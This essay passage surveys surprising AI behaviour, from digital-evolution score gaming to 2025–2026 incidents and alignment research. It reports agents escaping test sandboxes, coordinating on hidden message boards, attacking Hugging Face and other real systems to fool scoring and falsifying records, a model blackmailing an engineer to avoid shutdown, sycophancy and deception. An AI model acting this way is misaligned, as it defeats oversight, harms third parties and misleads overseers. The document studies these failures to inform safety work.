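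Researchers in digital evolution had been running into similar trouble since at least the 1990s. They make many copies of a program with random changes, keep the copies that score best and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. In one, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by how fast they moved. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that briefly reached high speed by falling over. Sims changed the simulation so that this first fall no longer counted toward the score.

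Westley Weimer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty software. One of the programs was supposed to sort lists, and their test checked that the output was in order. The algorithm produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria had a more stubborn problem when he tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population eventually rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to respond to the test environment's particular inputs by not copying, and so passed the test. Ofria made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones, but speeds rose again because programs now varied their behaviour at random and sometimes passed. He finally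 measured their speed in the main environment.

Ofria's first remedy failed because he had corrected only the difference he knew about. Speed was still punished in his test but rewarded in the environment where the programs lived. The programs could get around the test without intending to, because any mutant that happened to be slow in the test and fast elsewhere left more copies.

### Changing one input at Google

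Sims and Weimer could repair their tests fairly easily. Ten Google engineers (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described the more routine difficulty of keeping trained models working once other people depended on them. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, they summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add, remove or alter one input to a model, the weights on all the other inputs may change. The same goes for changes to the training data or the settings.

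Their paper has no worked example, but a toy model that predicts ad clicks shows how this happens. The model uses data from three past ads, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Ad | Picture | Discount | Top of page | Clicks per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The engineers start with only the first two inputs. The weights that give the smallest total squared error are 3 for a picture and 6 for a discount:

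$$\text{clicks} = 3 \times \text{picture} + 6 \times \text{discount}$$

This predicts 3, 6 and 9 clicks for the three ads, so each prediction is wrong by 2. Then someone adds the ad's position and retrains the model:

$$\text{clicks} = 2 \times \text{picture} + 5 \times \text{discount} + 3 \times \text{top}$$

Now all three predictions are exactly right. But both of the old weights have fallen, because they had included part of the top position's effect.

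The new input is 0 for a new ad with a picture, no discount and a place at the bottom of the page, but the ad's prediction still falls from 3 to 2. If another team at the company showed only ads with a prediction of at least 2.5, this one would disappear, even though the model had improved and nobody had changed that team's code.

When McDermott added an exception to R1, the existing rules at least stayed as they were. Retraining can move every weight at once.

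Sculley and colleagues also warned about teams that use a model's output without telling its owners, and about fixed cut-offs like the 2.5 above, which may stop making sense after retraining. They recommended monitoring predictions continuously in live use, since tests before release were not enough, and limiting how many actions a system could take before it alerted a person. Such limits are a form of containment that works even if the engineers cannot predict what the model will do. The paper gives no figures for how often these problems occurred, and all its authors worked for one company. But it describes ordinary maintenance, so it is a better guide to daily work than an account of a single spectacular failure.

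### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company already had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and had tested Tay with various groups of users. It expected wider use to improve the bot. Within a day Tay was posting racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Some users had told Tay to repeat their words. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked, although it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. Microsoft did not describe the weakness in detail, so it is hard to say how much of the abusive language Tay had learned from users and how much it had only repeated on command.

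The people in Microsoft's trials had presumably not tried to make Tay offensive, but some Twitter users did, and they could keep trying messages until one worked. Szegedy and colleagues had needed mathematics to find inputs that a network would misclassify, while Tay's users needed only ordinary conversation. Microsoft could still switch Tay off, but by then its offensive messages had reached the public.

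### The tank story

A much older story about a trained network is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified the researchers' own test photographs perfectly but failed on new ones. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

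Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the story going back to 1992 and found that the details varied. The clue was sunshine in some versions, and the time of day or how the film was developed in others. In one version the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, and in another it distinguishes real tanks from plywood copies. None leads back to a report by the people who supposedly did the work. Gwern thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested at a conference that some early research on detecting tanks might have had this problem. But that research had used a properly constructed set of photographs. jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, also looked for a source and found a version printed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but no original.

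Similar mistakes did happen. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled a friend in Italy whose early network could tell chorales by Bach from those of music students. Minsky noticed in the scores that one corner of the page usually had a whole note in one group and four quarter notes in the other. His friend confirmed that the network had been relying on this difference. Minsky told the story decades later, but he was describing something he had seen himself.

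People seem to have repeated the tank story because they found it easy to believe. Long before deep learning, people already suspected that a network could pass its test for the wrong reason, and the story expressed that suspicion. But it is poor evidence of what engineers in particular believed, because philosophers and textbook writers told it too, and some of the people who told it warned that it might not be true. People who told the story also didn't necessarily check their own data more carefully.

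Even real experiments can turn into legends. Gwern traces a popular story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background to an experiment in which researchers trained the network badly on purpose, to find out whether people would notice.

### What collections of surprises leave out

We know about most of these cases because they surprised somebody, so they don't show how common surprises were. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Ninety surprises would be 9 per cent of 1,000 experiments, but less than 0.1 per cent of 100,000. These collections also omit successes, such as the neural networks that read cheques from 1996 onward.

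Surprises may also be undercounted. Lehman and colleagues say researchers usually treated an unexpected result as a nuisance, fixed the bug and told only their peers. A company has even less reason to publish an embarrassing failure that its customers never noticed. Once readers know the cause of a surprise, they tend to think they would have predicted it, so they may underestimate how surprised the builders were.

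Reports of the opposite surprise are rarer. In later work on language models, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* described about 750 coding problems that its researchers built to study how models learn to exploit flaws in the problems' tests. The researchers had more trouble than expected getting the models to exploit these flaws.

Systematic evaluations avoid this problem because they count both successes and failures. Cooper and colleagues ran one in 1997, reporting error rates over all 4,352 test patients. But those error rates did not reveal the asthma problem, which the team found because someone read a rule and thought it looked wrong.

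## Language models and agents: surprises since 2020

The pneumonia models answered one question about one disease, using 46 facts about each patient. Language models are much harder to check, because people use the same model for homework, medical advice, programming and conversation, and no developer can test it on everything they will ask. Developers depend on tests because, as with earlier networks, they have no rules to read. Once a model can use software tools, its mistakes can affect other people's computers as well as the person reading its answers.

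### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023, seven years after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to selected users in more than 169 countries. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 per cent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up.

Some long conversations with Bing's chatbot went badly. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from DeepLearning.AI, the chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he and his spouse did not love each other. Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep, GeekWire reported.

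Microsoft blamed long chats and the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. It said chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The company had expected people to use the chatbot for search, but some used it for entertainment, which Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision". It also said it could not develop such a product solely in the lab.

In another post in the same series, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per chat and 50 per day for each user. This prevented the long chats that caused trouble, but did not change how the model would respond in one. Only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages, so Microsoft was probably right that most users would never encounter the problem. But the chatbot had so many users that reporters found it within days.

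### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*), and expected most people to find the change fairly subtle. Instead the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

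OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The problem arose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the model for highly rated answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes made at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

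Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing signals score an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one. The new ratings signal adds 6 points to the flattering answer, and another change adds 5. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 4 or 5 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 1, so training makes flattery more common.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. The user trial also had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

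Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the measurements supported releasing the update. The company went with the measurements and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already clearly discouraged sycophancy. But adjustments meant to improve the model changed its manner towards users in general, and OpenAI failed to predict this because its tests did not reveal it. Google's engineers had warned about such side effects in 2015. Researchers have produced more extreme versions in experiments on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones.

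OpenAI quickly undid the whole update by returning to an older version, which it could do without knowing exactly which part had caused the flattery. It concluded that it "can't predict every issue" and that no launch is really small. It also promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

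### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. It had tested the sandbox beforehand.

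The agents got out. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from a Redwood researcher. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

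Most of the trouble started with tasks that the agents could not solve. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, but those accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had read a public paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

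OpenAI illustrated its account with the CoastRunners boat, but the boat's behavior did earn points. The agents had misread the rules of the score they were pursuing, so even an engineer who knew exactly how OpenAI's scoring worked could not have predicted the attack from that knowledge alone.

Agents attacked Hugging Face despite clear instructions. METR found that they had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many acknowledged in their chains of thought, the working notes that models write before they act, that the attack was outside their task. One paused for this reason but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

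OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. An average over the whole test would have hidden how common the behaviour was in this group.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. While it was training a model that contributed to the one mainly responsible, the agents tried more and more often to cheat by probing the systems around them, and training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes the messaging began because it had trained agents to work in teams, and the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. This would help explain why some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the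 others, which is hard to account for if each agent was pursuing only its own score.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed a shared service. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had made another board. The people in charge of the repair had not known about the first one, and erasing it had not changed the models' tendency to build one.

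OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that it should never have happened. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But it expressed some confidence in its safeguards, most of which had not been running during the test. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That calculation may overstate how well the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had used this one to improve its monitors' detection of the same behaviour. The company warned that future incidents might look different.

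The investigation also showed how hard it has become to explain what a system did. The pneumonia team had found its asthma problem by reading one rule. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The chains of thought were a richer record than the boat had left, but the team could not read them all, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small trials.

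METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the only explanation of its origins comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outsiders should be able to find out, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. People who study AI risk for a living had not expected the attack either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident".

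### Intrusions at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. It found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs.

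That is about one run in 23,500. Most collections of surprises have no such figure, but this one is hard to interpret because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, including those in which it never came across a real system to attack. The rate among runs in which a model did come across one must be higher, perhaps much higher.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a mistake in setting up the test environments. A model that attacked a real company may therefore have just been following its instructions. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes a more troubling case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real.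 An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In the remaining case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour.

All these models had received safety training, yet two of them responded in opposite ways to the same discovery. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest cases dated from April, and although Anthropic could have stopped any of these runs at once, it didn't know about the problem for about three months.

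Meta disclosed a similar case in August. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, a firm it had hired to run security tests, had given a model internet access. Anthropic had also worked with Irregular. The newspaper grouped the incident with other reports of models "going rogue", but eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports Irregular's statement that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Both descriptions are incomplete, because people made the mistake that let the model reach the internet, but the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service.

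Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had stayed focused on finishing their assigned tests, so these incidents don't suggest that the models had ambitions of their own. This is only partly reassuring to engineers, because they normally use agents by assigning them tasks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model promised a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking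 with them (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was worse in both respects than OpenAI's previous models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

Engineers usually expect a new version of a product to keep the old one's good qualities. OpenAI had also said in August that it was already building better alignment training into its next generation of models. If GPT-6.1 Astra received that training, the training was not enough.

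On the other hand, OpenAI's tests found the problem before any customer did, and the company acted on them. In April 2025 it had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, at a time when a poor result on deception would not normally have stopped a launch. Seventeen months later, such a result led it to cancel a planned product. Cancelling a product is expensive, so the decision probably reflected real concern, although OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after July. Jackson credits the company for the decision and for its calls to "pace" AI development, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

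### Stress tests and ordinary use

Many alarming results come from tests that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour. Some of these tests use a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety training, or a "model organism", which researchers have deliberately trained to behave dangerously. Such tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often customers will encounter it.

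This objection partly applies to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, given some of them impossible tasks, and left out protections that its customers' models have. It later tested how readily a model would break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

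Even a 100-fold reduction leaves some misbehavior. If a model hypothetically misbehaved in one out of 1,000 tasks without protections, it would do so in one out of 100,000 with them. A company whose agents carried out ten million tasks would still have 100 incidents to deal with.

The incident also differed from a staged experiment. As far as METR could establish, the main model was neither a helpful-only model nor a model organism, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public. OpenAI was trying to measure hacking skill, not to test whether its agents would break out. The message boards had first appeared in May, during training. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that companies had run similar ones for years. In Saxe's view, the models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect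 real systems.

Bing's outbursts and GPT-4o's flattery were different because they affected people using a finished product, and they were much milder than the intrusions. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception appeared only in OpenAI's tests, and since the company withheld the model, nobody knows how it would have behaved with customers. It might have behaved better than the tests suggested, as models running with ChatGPT's usual protections did on ExploitGym, or worse, as GPT-4o did after its update passed automated tests and pleased the users who tried it. OpenAI recognised the flattery problem only after a weekend of real use.

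## Experiments on predicting and changing model behaviour

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to test how well they can predict a language model's behaviour, find out what training has done to the model, and correct it. They decide beforehand what to change and what to count, unlike in the failures involving the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack, where nobody had arranged the conditions in order to learn from them.

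### Forecasting what larger models can do

Developers can predict a language model's loss quite accurately before they train it. The loss here measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Over a wide range it follows a power law:

$$L = aC^{-b}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. If *b* is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent.

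In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers who can predict a model's loss still cannot tell from it what the model will be able to do. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the daily weather. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The rate was 8 per cent for a version with 13 billion weights and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30 per cent on a multiple-choice test at every size under 6 billion weights, when guessing would give 25 per cent, but it reached 60 per cent at 280 billion.

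Later in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent", meaning that larger models have them, smaller models lack them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. The usual score for addition gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a four-digit answer right with probability *p*⁴ and a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

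| Each digit right | Whole four-digit answer right | Whole ten-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |

The model improves by the same 20 points at each step, but someone who looked only at the last column would think it had suddenly learned to add.

GPT-3's results look less abrupt when we work backwards in the same way. The largest model was more than 13 times the size of the middle one. If every answer had four digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean that the models got about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of the digits right. This calculation assumes that errors in different digits are independent, which is not quite true because a mistake in carrying also spoils the next digit. But when Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for their arithmetic, the improvement also became much smoother.

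Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that all-or-nothing scores could hide gradual progress, so the two papers disagreed less than their titles suggested. The jump in scores can still matter in practice, even if the underlying skill grew steadily. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, and a ten-step attack on a computer system usually fails if one step is wrong. A developer who tracked only successful attacks might get very little warning that a model was close to completing one.

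Partial credit makes forecasting easier, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Ganguli and colleagues noted that the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues chose their examples of sudden abilities to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common such jumps are. Developers still take sudden jumps seriously as a possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

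### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, made their best-known discovery by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they were studying whether models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

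As expected, the new model wrote insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40. To test whether it really was misaligned, they asked for a napalm recipe, which it refused to provide. Then they tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Some answers recommended taking expired medication, and others proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

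The fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The rate depended heavily on which questions the researchers asked, and it also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes a model that stayed normal after the team trained it on the same requests with secure answers. Another model stayed normal after training on the insecure answers, because the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to change the model. The model changed when the examples showed an assistant giving flawed code to people who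 had not asked for it.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder, the respondents rated the real results "highly surprising", particularly the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than most stories of surprise, because the respondents gave their ratings before the results were public. But they did not forecast how often the model would misbehave, so we can't calculate how wrong their expectations were. The team also used the survey to emphasise how unexpected its discovery was, and might not have mentioned the survey if the respondents had been unsurprised.

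Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that it supported an increasingly common intuition among alignment researchers that all current methods of alignment are "highly superficial". This is consistent with the survey, since a researcher could believe that safety training is shallow and still not guess that bad code would undo it.

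OpenAI researchers soon offered an explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after this training and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

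The researchers called the feature with the strongest effect a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice brings out the unpleasant ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. When they looked for web pages that matched these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

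The villain explanation may be incomplete. In a 2026 critique of misalignment research, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on unusual tastes in art and on a fondness for toilet humour, with no malicious content. An AI model classified 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers as misaligned, about the same as the 4 per cent that other researchers had reported after training on flawed code. Perhaps any sufficiently odd training weakens a model's usual character. The grader may also have sometimes mistaken strangeness for malice. Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect, though the tests differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 per cent for models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

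The damage was easy to reverse, which is encouraging for developers. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on 200 good examples, the misalignment disappeared. The toxic feature sometimes became more active before their ordinary tests detected any misbehaviour, so it might serve as an early warning.

It is harder to say how often this happens outside the laboratory. Most of the training data in these experiments came from AI models that researchers had told to give wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they got broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the retrained one had become slightly incoherent. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned either, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. That behaviour is closer than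 broad misalignment to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Searching for planted behaviour

Betley's team knew what it had trained its model on, but developers may not know which part of a huge training run has produced an unwanted behaviour, or that the behaviour exists. Auditing exercises test whether developers could find such behaviour, which is a first step towards explaining it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in how other programs scored its answers, and to conceal that it did this. They then asked four teams who did not know about the hidden objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. Four teams are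 too few to give a reliable success rate, and the exercise does not show how much the weights and the data each helped.

People cannot repeat a search for a model's hidden objective once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, but when Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were both important.

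The newer AuditBench tests extend this work from one model to 56. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, among them flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming problems that have no solution. They trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that described how the model behaved, then trained all of them not to confess. An agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

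When the agent could only chat with the suspect model, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools for examining the model's internals did less well, although they had seemed essential in the earlier exercise. They helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but with models trained in other ways they often made no difference or distracted the agent. One honesty tool led models to admit to faults they did not have.

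Success depended just as much on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22 per cent for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points. An auditor who had practised only on the easiest group would be far too confident.

Anthropic's real audits do better when the model is not hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is reassuring about crude sabotage, but most researchers are worried about models that hide their intentions.

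In all these exercises, researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. Unlike a real auditor, the AuditBench agents also had the information that there was something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than unwanted behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training. The 14 behaviours were limited to those the researchers thought of, and there is no way to tell how closely they resemble any hidden behaviours that future models may have.

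### Training that carries over to new situations

Finding a harmful behaviour is of limited use if developers cannot remove it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's email agent learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer.

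*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but this worked surprisingly poorly. They got much better results when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked the AI for advice.

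| Additional training | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The advice conversations were as effective as the largest set of practice dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in them was never the one tempted to misbehave.

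More importantly, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits as well. A developer who relied on the first method could therefore end up with a model that passed the test but was hardly any safer, and would also have made the test unreliable. Ofria had a similar problem with programs that copied themselves slowly only where he was measuring them.

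Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In their view, when the model had to act through tools in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic therefore trained experimental models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and in others the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

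These corrections worked even in situations quite unlike the training examples. But the researchers found them by trial and error, and say they do not fully understand why some of them work. The main tests covered only blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic concentrated on these because earlier models had failed such tests. Ordinary customers will rarely put a model in these situations, so a score of zero is weak evidence about its everyday faults.

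In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so an engineer who knew only about the last stage of training could not have predicted which values each would have.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" when describing the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem when they trained on practice dilemmas, but they had also found some methods that did generalise. Developers lack a dependable way to tell beforehand whether a method will generalise.

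Anthropic's released models provide a less controlled test. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package during a security test, in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, according to figures that Help Net Security published in November 2026. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the same improvement alongside better results at finding software flaws, so Anthropic does not seem to have made the model safer just by making it less capable.

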